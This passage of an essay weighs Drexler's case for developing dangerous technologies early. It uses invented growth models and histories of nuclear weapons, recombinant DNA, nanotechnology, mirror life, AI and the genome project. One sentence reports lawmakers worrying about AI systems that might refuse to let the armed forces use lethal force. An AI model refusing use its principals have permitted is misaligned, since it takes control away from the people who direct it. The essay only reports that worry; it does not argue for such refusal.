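- a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible
- a 40% chance that it would then follow before 2040

This gives about 3%. So if nanotechnology arrives by 2040, there is, by his numbers, a 60–75% chance that AI will have come first. His 16% estimate now looks low. If that estimate were 80% and nothing else changed, the product would rise from about 3% to 16%, and AI would come first in about nine cases out of ten.

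If AI does most of the engineering, molecular manufacturing may be one of Aird's rare cases, in which early work adds to debate without changing the arrival date much. That is a better argument for starting early than the model provides, but it holds only if early work doesn't lead to better computers. Experts who have looked at the whole question are unsure whether faster progress would be good or bad overall. Coefficient Giving's *Atomically precise manufacturing*, a review by a large charitable funder, is "highly uncertain" about how to weigh the risks and benefits.

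Brain emulation has a similar problem. *Superintelligence 27* reports Bostrom's worry that people who try to build emulations may end up with *neuromorphic* AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying anyone's mind. To emulate a brain, researchers have to learn how neurons process signals and how the connections between them change with experience. An AI developer could use some of this knowledge without waiting for the rest. An emulation project might therefore help someone build AI before it produces an emulation, even if the people behind it started early so that emulations would come first.

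Eckersley and Sandberg advise scanning brains before understanding them. One advantage of this order is that a scan records how neurons are connected but does not explain how they learn, so it is less useful to AI developers. But scanning first raises the risk of a sudden breakthrough in neuroscience, which a planner would have to weigh against this advantage.

Bostrom thought the case for promoting brain emulation was stronger for someone who doubts that people can learn to control AI, worries little about neuromorphic AI, and expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. The last condition now looks doubtful. AI has advanced a great deal without closely copying the brain, while human brain emulation is still far off, so a push for emulation today would probably not make it arrive before AI.

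### Secret programmes and hobbyists

Which dangers come first also depends on who does the work. In a 2014 interview, Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, compared a secret state programme to develop molecular manufacturing with a gradual, public effort by hobbyists and academics (notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell, *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014*).

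Phoenix thought that a secret programme might need as little as ten years and might give no warning. A government could work on several components at once and design products in advance, so that the products would be ready as soon as the machines were. Snodin considers such a programme very unlikely, and thinks informed people would probably notice if the relevant academics stopped publishing. Phoenix had already argued that a government would need physicists and chemists but not the most prominent ones, so outsiders might not notice that anyone was missing.

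On this path, the early danger is the kind of arms race that Drexler and his co-authors feared. Rivals might attack the leading country before it could mass-produce new weapons, or the leading country might attack its rivals to stop them from catching up.

Hobbyists and academics would move in smaller steps. Phoenix's model was RepRap, a project begun in 2005 to build a plastic printer that could print its own plastic parts. He thought a similar, well-planned effort had a reasonable chance of building objects a thousandth of a millimetre across within five years. Such a group's tools would not multiply exponentially, and it would not soon have the money and coordination to build a *nanofactory*, a general-purpose machine that could make more nanofactories. Society would therefore have some years to get used to weak versions of the technology. Phoenix considered this path safer because it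 was gradual, had no military component and was less likely to give one country a dangerous lead.

The notes call this a reversal of his previous position but do not explain what that was. His organisation's earlier statements give a good idea. In the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), its director, Mike Treder, called for an international body to oversee the technology. He thought the body might take 20 years to set up and the technology could arrive sooner. In Cascio's interview *Revolution in a Box* (2006), the organisation called for "responsible rapid development". It wanted the technology developed as fast as was safe, because it thought the only realistic alternative was irresponsible development. It also wanted precautions against an arms race, and no monopoly by any nation, bloc or company.

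Phoenix seems to have kept his fear of an arms race but given up his preference for speed. He had less to reconsider about openness, because he had already defended open-source designs for nanofactory products in the 2006 interview. He argued then that suppressing them might not prevent many weapons but would probably deprive the world of defences.

The two time estimates are a problem for Drexler. If an international body takes 20 years to set up and a secret programme takes ten, governments have to start setting up the body ten years before anyone starts the programme. A debate that starts when development does would be too late, even if the programme were public.

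Phoenix's preferred path also conflicts with Bostrom's rule for nanotechnology. Bostrom wanted defences in place before many independent powers could get the weapons, and warned that a technology becomes extremely hard to contain once many people share it. On Phoenix's path, hobbyists would share their methods from the beginning. Phoenix himself thought attacking with nanofactories would be much easier than defending against them, and that someone would probably try to make grey goo eventually. So the public path may make an early war between states less likely but increase the later danger from small groups. Before anyone promoted this path, Phoenix wanted experts to study whether a secret programme would probably lead to devastating war, and whether the technology was simply too dangerous for hobbyists.

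An early start seems to favour public development, because early work is cheap and has little military value. Phoenix put worldwide spending on molecular manufacturing in 2014 at about $1 million a year, excluding any secret project. But he expected that once most people agreed the technology was possible, many more would start working on it, possibly including armed forces. A successful public project might therefore prompt the secret programme it was meant to forestall, and give that programme published methods to start from.

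### Can anyone choose the order?

To predict which of two technologies will come first, a forecaster has to compare two uncertain dates. Suppose each forecast has a standard error of ten years, and the errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve. The forecast of the gap between the dates has a standard error of about 14 years. If the forecaster expects the defence one year before the danger, it has only about a 53% chance of coming first, so a plan that depends on such a small gap is little more reliable than a coin toss. If the expected gap is 20 years, the chance is about 92%.

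The order in which technologies arrive is not always harder to predict than their dates, though. Errors in the predicted dates can be related, since better computers could bring both an attack and its defence forward without changing their order. And anyone can predict with confidence that shields made by assemblers will come after assemblers, without knowing when either will arrive.

Forecasts of the dates have been poor. In *Molecular Manufacturing: Start Planning* (2003), Phoenix had "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and thought it might take only ten years. Nearly 20 years later, Snodin's median date was 2110, almost 90 years away. *Superintelligence 27* warns that the arguments about order have many steps and can fail at any of them.

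Even people who know which order they want may do work that makes it less likely. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He sees the basic danger as the power that superintelligence would give people, who could then easily create other dangerous technologies. Making a system reliably obey its owner does not remove that danger. If he is right, some of the work that Bostrom's principle seems to favour makes the order worse.

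Policymakers are nevertheless considering proposals of this kind. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes recommendations for dealing with AI that automates AI research. They include working faster on ways to verify what AI developers are doing, investing more in society's resilience, and shifting computing power and talent from advancing AI to using it. None of these requires forecasting an exact date. Another recommendation is to extend the American lead to give the United States more time to manage the risks. This resembles Bostrom's exception for responsible countries, and its obvious weakness is that rival governments will not agree on which country is responsible.

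Debate can also change the order of arrival. In the example, the early start leaves a gap of one year but gives the public 18.5 more years in which to close it. If each extra year of debate brings the defence forward by just 20 days, the defence arrives in time. That is a modest requirement, since public debate could win money for detectors or vaccines decades earlier than they would otherwise get it. But debate may also excite researchers or alarm generals, which would bring the dangerous technology forward too, so debate narrows the gap only if it speeds up the defence more.

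Bostrom wanted public debate as well as a safer order of arrival. In a 2001 interview with Nanotechnology Now, *Nick Bostrom*, he proposed temporary regulation of dangerous uses, faster work on shields and other beneficial technologies, and informed public debate. In his 2002 paper, he explained why debate could be urgent. He thought that if a laboratory built an assembler before anyone had a defence, the responsible powers might have to stop its spread, by force if necessary. Democracies would find this hard without public support, and they could not wait for a demonstration of the danger, because the demonstration "might itself be the end".

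## Does serious debate begin when serious development begins?

An early start gives the public more time only if people are debating during the slow early years. In the basic model, the team that starts in year 0 needs more than fourteen years to do the first tenth of the work. If nobody outside the project takes an interest before then, almost half of the thirty years pass without a debate.

### What a late debate does to the model

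Suppose that debate starts only when developers have done a share *q* of the work. With the same invented numbers as before, it then starts in year

*B*(*s*) = 5 · log₂(2^(*s*/5) + 63*q*)

The public has the years between *B* and the technology's arrival:

| Debate begins | Years of debate, start in year 0 | Years of debate, start in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| When work begins | 30.0 | 11.5 |
| When 10% of the work is done | 15.7 | 9.1 |
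| When 25% is done | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| When 50% is done | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| On arrival | 0 | 0 |

If debate begins only once 10% of the work is done, starting early adds about six and a half years of debate, compared with eighteen and a half in Drexler's version. If debate begins only once half the work is done, starting early adds only about fifteen months of debate, and the technology arrives about eighteen months sooner. The public would then lose more time before the technology arrives than it gained for debate.

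Drexler's argument can still hold if debate begins a fixed number of years after work does. Suppose people begin to argue seven years after work begins, however little the developers have done by then. An early start leaves 23 years for debate and a late start leaves 4.5, so the difference is still 18.5 years. The argument is much weaker if people wait to see progress before they debate, because the early team makes so little progress.

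Debate might also start for reasons unrelated to development. A book that alarms people in year 10 would give them 20 years to debate before the technology arrives if the project started in year 0, and 21.5 years if it started in year 20. Starting early would then shorten the debate. Judging the first premise therefore requires knowing what set off past debates as well as when they began.

### Nuclear weapons

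Physicists published the discovery of nuclear fission in early 1939, and newspapers reported it. That October, after receiving a letter from Albert Einstein, President Franklin Roosevelt set up a small committee on uranium. The US Army took charge of building a bomb in 1942, in what became the Manhattan Project. The United States first tested a bomb on 16 July 1945 and bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

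Development therefore took three to six years, depending on whether it began with the committee's work or the army's. Serious public debate began only after the bomb had destroyed a city. More than 100,000 people worked on the project, most of them without knowing what they were making. Harry Truman did not learn the details until after he became president in April 1945.

A few insiders did argue about the atomic bomb before anyone used it. In June 1945 a group of project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited land first. The debate was serious in that it could have changed the decision, but the public and nearly all lawmakers had no part in it.

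Drexler's supporters could reply, with some justification, that this was a wartime project and that Drexler wanted open development. Physicists published their work on fission freely until 1940, when many agreed to hold papers back because of the war. A bomb project that began in peacetime might have been easier to discover. But a government that expects a decisive weapon has a reason for secrecy in peacetime too, and Phoenix thought that a secret programme to develop molecular manufacturing might give no warning. If the public learns of a technology only when somebody uses it, starting work early gives people no extra time to debate it beforehand.

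Secrecy also limited the next debate. In late 1949 American officials argued over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. The public already knew that nuclear weapons existed, but the officials argued mostly in secret. Some news of the argument reached the public in November, and at the end of January 1950 Truman announced that the work would go ahead. The first full test came almost three years later, so the public had time to debate the weapon before it was ready, but very little time before the decision to build it.

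### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, supports Drexler's view best of the five cases. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues put recombined DNA into bacteria, which copied it. Scientists who heard about the work at a conference that summer asked for a public letter about its possible hazards. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten others asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. The US National Institutes of Health issued official guidelines the following year.

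Most of the people at Asilomar were scientists, although some lawyers and journalists attended. A wider argument began in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on a laboratory Harvard was planning and halted some of the research for several months. Congress considered several bills over the next two years but passed none. Serious public debate therefore began about three years after serious development by a strict definition, and about one year after by a looser one.

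Either delay was short compared with the time left for debate. US regulators approved the first medicine made with the new technique, human insulin, in 1982, so the public had at least six years to debate the technology before it did much good. The epidemics that some people feared from laboratory bacteria never happened.

The debate started because researchers gave a warning, not because a government had decided to fund the field. Development still helped, because these researchers were doing the experiments themselves, which is why they understood them and why other scientists listened. An open project produces people like this, and that is a better reason to expect early debate than funding alone.

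The history of recombinant DNA doesn't show whether debate depends on how much time has passed or how much progress has been made, because the first important experiments came almost as soon as development began. If the early experiments had failed for ten years, Berg and his colleagues would have had much less to warn about.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology should be the fairest test, since Drexler had it in mind when he made the argument. President Bill Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and federal money followed. Serious development seemed to have begun.

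By then, "nanotechnology" had two meanings. In *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, Keiper (2003) distinguished mainstream nanotechnology, which was mostly materials science, from the molecular manufacturing that Drexler had described. Mainstream nanotechnology had already produced sunscreens, stain-resistant clothing and tennis equipment, but nobody knew how to make an assembler, the main component of molecular manufacturing. Drexler complained that if research on waterproof fabric coatings was nanotechnology, the term had become "almost meaningless". The initiative mainly funded mainstream nanotechnology, so by a strict definition it did not begin serious development of molecular manufacturing.

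The start of serious development did coincide with a lively argument about Drexler's ideas. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published a widely read essay in *Wired* that suggested giving up some technologies, including nanotechnology, because they were too dangerous. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of escaped nanomachines, was a bestseller in 2002. Prince Charles expressed concern the next year. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, wrote that the "vehement debate" one former White House adviser had predicted "has just now begun". He wanted people to have that debate soon, because thinking carefully becomes harder as the science gets closer to working and the argument grows more intense.

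If Reynolds was right about the date, the debate began three years after the initiative and seventeen years after *Engines of Creation*. This timing roughly fits Drexler's premise. But the essay and the novel would probably have drawn attention without the initiative, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The debate also reached fewer people than the headlines suggest. In polls that Peter D. Hart Research Associates ran for the Woodrow Wilson Center between 2006 and 2008, more than four in ten American adults said they had heard nothing at all about nanotechnology. By then the government had been funding it under that name for at least six years.

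#### How funding narrowed the debate

In late 2003 Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised nearly $3.7 billion for the field. The New Atlantis, a journal that supported a fair hearing for Drexler, reported in 2004 that an earlier version of the bill had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically sound, with a timeline and a research agenda if possible. The study in the final version covered only "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into structures without a machine to place them. Chemists had already achieved that, so the study as worded could reveal little about assemblers.

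Drexler's allies blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented mainstream nanotechnology companies. Its president, F. Mark Modzelewski, dismissed the charge as an elaborate fantasy. But according to The New Atlantis, another Alliance official had already told a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed.

Meanwhile, scientists disagreed about whether there was anything to debate. Smalley had told a congressional subcommittee in 1999 that Drexler's version was "just a dream" and would always be a fantasy. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed his exchange with Drexler on 1 December 2003, two days before President George W. Bush signed the law. The two men largely failed to address each other's arguments, and Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children. Readers would not have learned from the exchange whether to worry about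 molecular manufacturing.

Phoenix attributed the hostility to fears about funding. According to GiveWell's notes from its 2014 interview with him, he said that many leaders of the field, including some in the national initiative and the NanoBusiness Alliance, decided to oppose molecular manufacturing because they feared policymakers might associate nanotechnology with catastrophe and cut funding for all of it. He also said that scientists who worked on molecular manufacturing began to find their careers limited in the mid-1990s, before the initiative existed.

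This is a serious problem for Drexler's first premise. A funding programme gives researchers and companies something to lose, and they may protect it by keeping the most alarming possibilities out of the discussion. Starting the programme earlier would have created the same incentive sooner.

The evidence for Phoenix's account is fairly good but one-sided. Keiper gives much the same reason for the mainstream researchers' animosity, but like Phoenix he took Drexler's ideas seriously. Many researchers sincerely thought that molecular manufacturing was impossible, and Phoenix lists scepticism as another cause of the career problems. Researchers who thought the idea was both nonsense and bad for business could have opposed it for either reason or both. The approach to McCain's staff is stronger evidence, because there an industry group acted to remove an official inquiry.

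The law did provide for studies of the ethical, legal and social effects of nanotechnology, and other researchers were looking into its effects on health. So funding produced debate, but mainly about the materials it was paying for.

The question of feasibility still received a little attention. In 2006 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published the review that the law required. It spent four pages on the subject, according to Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015). The reviewers found no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not consider them a reliable guide to what future machines could do, and they recommended funding experiments. By 2015 there was still no consensus on whether the technology was feasible, so debate about what to do with it had hardly begun.

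### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins. Mirror life would be made from the opposite forms. Immune systems, viruses and predators might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread unchecked through people, animals and plants.

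Scientists at first discussed the danger privately, in small meetings. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, 38 of them publicly called for a halt to any attempt to create mirror bacteria on 12 December 2024. The group, which included two Nobel laureates, supported its warning with a 299-page technical report. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of a workshop, begins its account with the article the group published in *Science* that month.

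Nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay published at the time of the announcement, described the field as minor, with little funding, and said success was decades away unless AI or something else sped up biology. Still, some researchers had been working towards mirror life because they assumed it would be harmless, and many of them signed the warning after a fuller discussion.

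This may contradict Drexler's premise, depending on whether those few projects count as serious development. If they were too small to count, debate came first; otherwise, it began some years after development but still long before the technology arrived. Either way, debate did not need a large programme or a prototype to begin.

The debate has also continued. At a 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a global moratorium. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, as a step towards stronger government action. It expected regulating the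 key enabling technologies would need more discussion.

It is less clear that this debate is public, since the people involved are mostly scientists, funders and officials, and few voters have probably heard of the subject. The results so far are also modest. The UK's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, and Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert quoted in The Biologist, was disappointed that there had been no immediate moratorium. But researchers who might have built a mirror cell have said that nobody should, which may matter more than a law in a field this small.

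The time for debate may be shorter than it looked in 2024. The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life "is growing", as quoted by BBC Science Focus. Laboratories have already built several basic parts, including enzymes. Researchers in a separate field are trying to make an ordinary cell from scratch, and someone could combine the two lines of work. Much of the technology needed for mirror life would therefore keep improving even if everyone working on mirror life stopped. The World Health Organization said in February 2026 that no self-replicating mirror organism yet existed, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026).

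### AI before and after ChatGPT

DeepMind, now part of Google, set out to build general AI in 2010, and OpenAI had been working for seven years when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many warnings appeared in those years, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, so by Drexler's premise a serious debate should have been well under way by the time ChatGPT came out.

Figures on public opinion and lawmakers' activity make it possible to check whether serious debate begins when serious development does. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports answers to a question Pew Research Center has asked since 2021, and Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* gives the share of people who have heard a lot about AI. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) count hearings, reports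 and laws.

| Measure | Up to the end of 2022 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| US adults more concerned than excited about AI | 37% (2021), 38% (2022) | 52% (2023), 52% (2026) |
| US adults who have heard a lot about AI | 26% (2022) | 40% (2024), 47% (2025) |
| Witnesses at hearings on AI in Congress | 5 (2017), 18 (2022) | 131 (2023), 102 (2025) |
| Mentions of AI in congressional committee reports | 74 (2021–22) | 136 (2023–24) |
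| AI laws passed by US states | Fewer than 10 (2020) | 49 (2023), 150 (2025) |
| AI laws passed in 116 countries and territories | Highest year so far (2022) | 30 (2023), 40 (2024) |

Most of these measures rose sharply after ChatGPT's release. The number of witnesses in Congress rose sevenfold in a single year. Public concern rose by 14 percentage points between two Pew surveys, the first in December 2022, about two weeks after the release. So the change came while people were getting used to the product, not during the seven years OpenAI had worked without one.

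The last row of the table does not fit the pattern. The countries and territories in Stanford HAI's count passed more AI laws in 2022 than in either of the next two years, and ChatGPT came out too late in 2022 to have caused many of that year's laws. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act, the most ambitious of the new laws, in April 2021. Some lawmakers were clearly working on AI before the public paid much attention to it.

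That count is a poor guide to how serious the work was, because it includes any law that contains the words "artificial intelligence". One French law is on the list because it lets a media regulator use AI to look for online piracy. Before 2022, lawmakers also dealt mostly with AI that sorted job applicants or recognised faces, and said much less about the general AI that OpenAI and DeepMind were trying to build. The European Union had to add rules for general-purpose models to its AI Act after the original proposal.

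It is also hard to separate the product's effect on public concern from the effect of the warnings that followed. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, and leading researchers said that AI might cause human extinction. These warnings probably account for part of the rise in concern, but Bostrom and others had given similar ones for almost a decade with much less effect. People seem to have taken the warnings seriously once they could try a capable system, which fits OpenAI's reasoning for iterative deployment.

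#### How serious the debate has become

The debate has continued and has affected decisions. US states passed 150 AI laws in 2025. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, which counts slightly differently, found that they considered 1,208 bills, almost twice as many as the year before. In July 2025 the Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a spending bill. That December President Trump, who had already revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety, signed an order to challenge some of the state laws in court. Some of these decisions favor regulation and others oppose it, as one would expect in a serious debate.

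Lawmakers now have a wide range of concerns about AI. At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, members worried about federal employees giving sensitive data to chatbots, pornographic images of real people, and AI systems that might refuse to let the armed forces use lethal force (Office of Rep. Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026).

Companies have also become much more prominent in the debate. Stanford HAI found that industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 13% in 2017–18 to 37% in the Congress that began in 2025, while universities' share fell from 26% to 15%. Congress has good reason to question companies, since they now build most of the leading systems, but as with nanotechnology, the people who know the most also have the most to lose from restrictions.

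Public attention to AI is broad but not very deep. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults used chatbots in February, up from a third in 2024, and that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly. In June, 71% expected it to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years. Yet when Gallup (2026) asked Americans in July to name the country's most important problem, fewer than 0.5% mentioned computers or technology, and the figure had not gone above 1% in any month that year. Some people who worry about AI may have answered "jobs" instead, but only 1% gave that answer in July, so a politician who ignored AI would have risked losing few votes.

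Overall concern has hardly changed since 2023 either, although the systems have improved a great deal. Concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 but fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. People outside the United States had heard somewhat less about AI. Across the 25 countries in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 34% had heard a lot about it.

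#### What an earlier start on AI would have done

On the strictest reading of Drexler's premise, the AI debate came seven years late, or twelve if serious development began with DeepMind. The delay matters because the evidence suggests it was not a fixed number of years. People responded to a chatbot that could hold a conversation and write a passable essay, and OpenAI could not have built it without the chips and data of the early 2020s.

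Suppose a company like OpenAI had started in 1995, twenty years before OpenAI did. It could not have released anything like ChatGPT in 2002, because computers were far too weak. It might have brought the release forward by a few years, and the public would have noticed somewhat earlier. But better tools would also have followed soon afterwards, as they did in reality, and most of the extra twenty years would have passed before the debate began. This is close to the late-debate version of the model, in which an early start adds little time for debate.

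Weak chatbots existed from the 1960s onwards without leading to congressional hearings about the future of humanity. This is some evidence against an argument an optimist could make, that a company working openly for so long would have released something interesting along the way, and that even a weak chatbot might have started a debate if enough people had used it.

### Funding, products and warnings

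The five histories can be set side by side, although several of the dates depend on where one draws the line.

| Technology | Serious development | First serious debate | Arrival | What set off the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1939–42 | August 1945 | July 1945 | Use in war |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1974–76 | 1982 (first medicine) | A warning from researchers |
| Nanotechnology | 2000 for materials; little for molecular manufacturing | 2000–03, then faded | Not yet | Funding, an essay and a novel |
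| Mirror life | A few small projects before 2024 | December 2024 | Not yet | A warning from researchers |
| AI | 2010–15 | 2023 | Disputed | A product |

Only recombinant DNA fits Drexler's premise well. Nuclear weapons contradict it, and AI fits it only if debate can start seven or more years after development. Public funding for nanotechnology may have helped start a debate but then gave people a reason to narrow it. Debate about mirror life needed very little development.

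The Manhattan Project is enough to refute the claim that debate *always* begins with development, but these five cases cannot show how often development leads to debate. They were picked for being famous, which excludes any technology that somebody built quietly and nobody argued about. A different selection could also have given Drexler more support. The Human Genome Project, for example, set aside part of its budget for ethical and legal questions from the beginning. Most of the evidence comes from the United States. Three of the five technologies have no agreed date of arrival, so nobody knows yet how long their debates will last. No one can rerun history with an earlier start to see whether people would have begun arguing earlier.

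These cases suggest that products and warnings reach different people. ChatGPT reached the general public, and then lawmakers. The warnings about recombinant DNA and mirror life first reached scientists, who could act on them directly because they controlled the experiments. Such warnings seem to work best when a field is small and its members have little money at stake. They worked far less well for AI, where companies had strong reasons to continue.

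A warning also has to be believable. Drexler warned about nanotechnology in a popular 1986 book, and a Nobel laureate spent years publicly dismissing the warning as fantasy. The scientists who warned about mirror life had a long technical report and the support of two Nobel laureates and of people who had been trying to create mirror life. They came close to what Gerald Feinberg wanted for nanotechnology in 1990, which was a debate among informed people before serious development began.

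The remaining, more modest case for starting early is that a small open project can train people who understand a technology well enough to notice its dangers, and whom other scientists will trust when they speak up. But such a project could be much smaller than the organised effort Drexler had in mind, and would not need to make much progress. If the aim is to start the debate, paying a few dozen scientists to write a thorough report may do more than paying a few thousand to build the technology, and is less likely to bring the technology closer.

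## Does an early start make progress slower?

Even if public debate begins the day a project starts, an early start allows more time for it only if the early project takes longer than a later one would. Drexler expected it to take longer because an early team has poorer tools. In the basic model, improvements in the technology base double a team's pace every five years, whether or not anyone starts a project. But a large project buys instruments, trains people and publishes its results, all of which can make the tools improve faster. An early start may therefore hasten the same improvements that were expected to make a later team faster.

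### When starting speeds up the tools

Suppose the base doubles a team's pace every five years until somebody starts the project, and every three years from then on. These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones. A team that starts in year *s* begins at a rate of 2^(*s*/5) units a year, and in *L* years it does

work = (3 / ln 2) × 2^(*s*/5) × (2^(*L*/3) − 1)

The project still takes about 454 units of work, so

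*L*(*s*) = 3 · log₂(1 + 105 / 2^(*s*/5))

| Start (year) | Arrival (year) | Years between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 24.3 | 14.3 |
| 20 | 28.8 | 8.8 |
| 30 | 34.2 | 4.2 |

An early start still gives the public more time to debate, but it now brings the technology much sooner. Starting in year 0 instead of year 10 adds almost six years of debate and brings the technology four years sooner. In the basic model, it added almost ten years of debate and brought the technology only four months sooner.

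The reason is that tools now improve faster with a project running than without one. In a year of waiting, the base gets a fifth of the way to its next doubling. A project already under way makes the same progress in 0.6 years, so waiting a year can save at most about 0.6 years of work. In general, the most that each year of waiting can save, in years, is the new doubling time divided by the old one. If a start cut the doubling time from five years to one, waiting a year would save at most about ten weeks.

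Feedback makes waiting easier to justify. In the basic model, waiting was justified in year 0 only if a year without a project prepared society almost as much as a year with one. With feedback, it is justified if the year without a project prepares society about 60% as much.

Feedback reduces the benefit of an early start more if the debate starts late. Suppose people take no interest until developers have done 10% of the work. The public then has 9.6 years of debate if the project starts in year 0 and 8.7 if it starts in year 10. The early start adds less than a year of debate, and the technology still arrives four years sooner.

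The result is even worse for Drexler if only the early start sets off the acceleration. He expected later projects to be smaller, and a small team might buy everything it needs without its orders having much effect on the industries that supply it. A project starting in year 10 would then take 20.3 years, as in the basic model, while one starting in year 0 would take 20.2. The early start would add no time for debate, and the technology would arrive ten years sooner.

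### When a project cannot change its tools

At the opposite limit, the base improves but the project gets no benefit from it. Gottbrath's researcher, who buys one computer and keeps it to the end, is in this position. If a calculation would take *N* months on today's machine and computers double in speed every 18 months, a researcher who waits *s* months before buying one finishes after

*s* + *N* · 2^(−*s*/18) months

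Gottbrath and colleagues found that this total is smallest when the wait is *t*c · ln(*N*/*t*c), where *t*c is 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months. After that wait, the calculation takes about 26 months to run, however large it is. For example, a calculation that would take ten years on today's machine finishes in about five and a half years if the researcher waits 40 months before starting it.

With the basic model's slower doubling, the 26 months become 7.2 years. A team that must keep its first tools should wait until almost exactly year 30. Starting then, it would finish in year 37, compared with year 48 if it started in year 20 and year 124 if it started in year 10.

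A project that started in year 0 with no chance of success might still prompt public debate. The public could then have 37 years of debate without the technology arriving any earlier, though the weak chatbots of earlier decades prompted hardly any.

The advice to wait also depends on computers continuing to improve. *Simulations* (2012) makes the same argument to scientists who run large simulations, but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point, after which waiting no longer helps. Drexler's premise also depends on continued improvement, because a late team is faster only if the tools got better in the meantime.

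### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA, deliberately started early. It began in 1990, when reading that much DNA with the existing machines would have been extremely slow and expensive. Its planners allowed 15 years and $3 billion, and planned to spend much of the first few years mapping the genome and improving the technology.

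Early progress was as slow as Drexler would have predicted. By 1998, more than halfway through the planned period, the project had finished less than a tenth of the sequence. In the basic model, the team has done 11% of its work at the halfway point. But in roughly 15 months from early 1999, the public project's draft coverage of the genome rose from about a tenth to about nine-tenths.

Competition, as well as better machines, sped up the public Human Genome Project. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the company that owned the leading maker of sequencing machines announced a private competitor, soon named Celera Genomics, which planned to sequence the human genome in three years. The public project's funders responded with more money and an earlier deadline. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project declared its sequence complete in April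 2003, two years ahead of its original schedule.

Celera was faster than the public project partly because it could build on the project's earlier work. It produced a draft about two years after its founding, while the public project took ten. But Celera used the public project's data as well as its own, and its machines came from an industry for which the public project had been a major customer. If nobody had started in 1990, a company founded in 1998 would have had less data and probably worse machines, so Celera's speed is not good evidence that late starters are faster.

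The feedback continued after the sequence was complete. The US genome institute funded research on much cheaper sequencing, and it estimates that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from around $10 million in 2007 to less than $5,000 by the end of 2015. Companies hoping to sell sequencing machines did much of this work, so nobody can say how much later it would have happened without the project. But it is hard to believe that the price would have fallen as soon if nobody had tried to sequence a genome.

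Experts, at least, began the debate on time, because the Human Genome Project paid for it. The project's American funders spent about 3% of their budget, and later 5%, on research into ethical, legal and social questions. The researchers could expect to have until 2005 before the genome was sequenced, but the race with Celera produced a draft in 2000. Congress didn't pass its main law against genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers until 2008, though members had been proposing such laws since the mid-1990s.

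An early start therefore gave people some years of slow progress in which to think, but it did not guarantee that the work would stay slow. Once the sequence was within reach, a competitor joined the work, and the competition left people less time than the original schedule had allowed.

### What happens after a pause

If tools improve whether or not anyone uses them, a technology that stops for some outside reason should progress faster than before when work on it resumes. The fear of an overhang rests on this prediction, and checking it also tests Drexler's premise. If developers resume at their old pace, the pause didn't reduce the work left to do, and development is no faster when it starts late than when it starts early.

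In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, Heninger searched for such leaps in 21 case studies of technological records and a database of 135 entries, most of which give a technology's cost and output over time. He looked through several hundred graphs for steady growth, followed by a pause with an outside cause and then rapid growth back to the old trend. He also looked for technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

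The closest case he found was the land speed record. Drivers stopped setting records in 1939, when war shifted industry to other work, and made little progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and record speeds rose very fast for two years. But speeds did not quite return to the old trend, and another pause followed.

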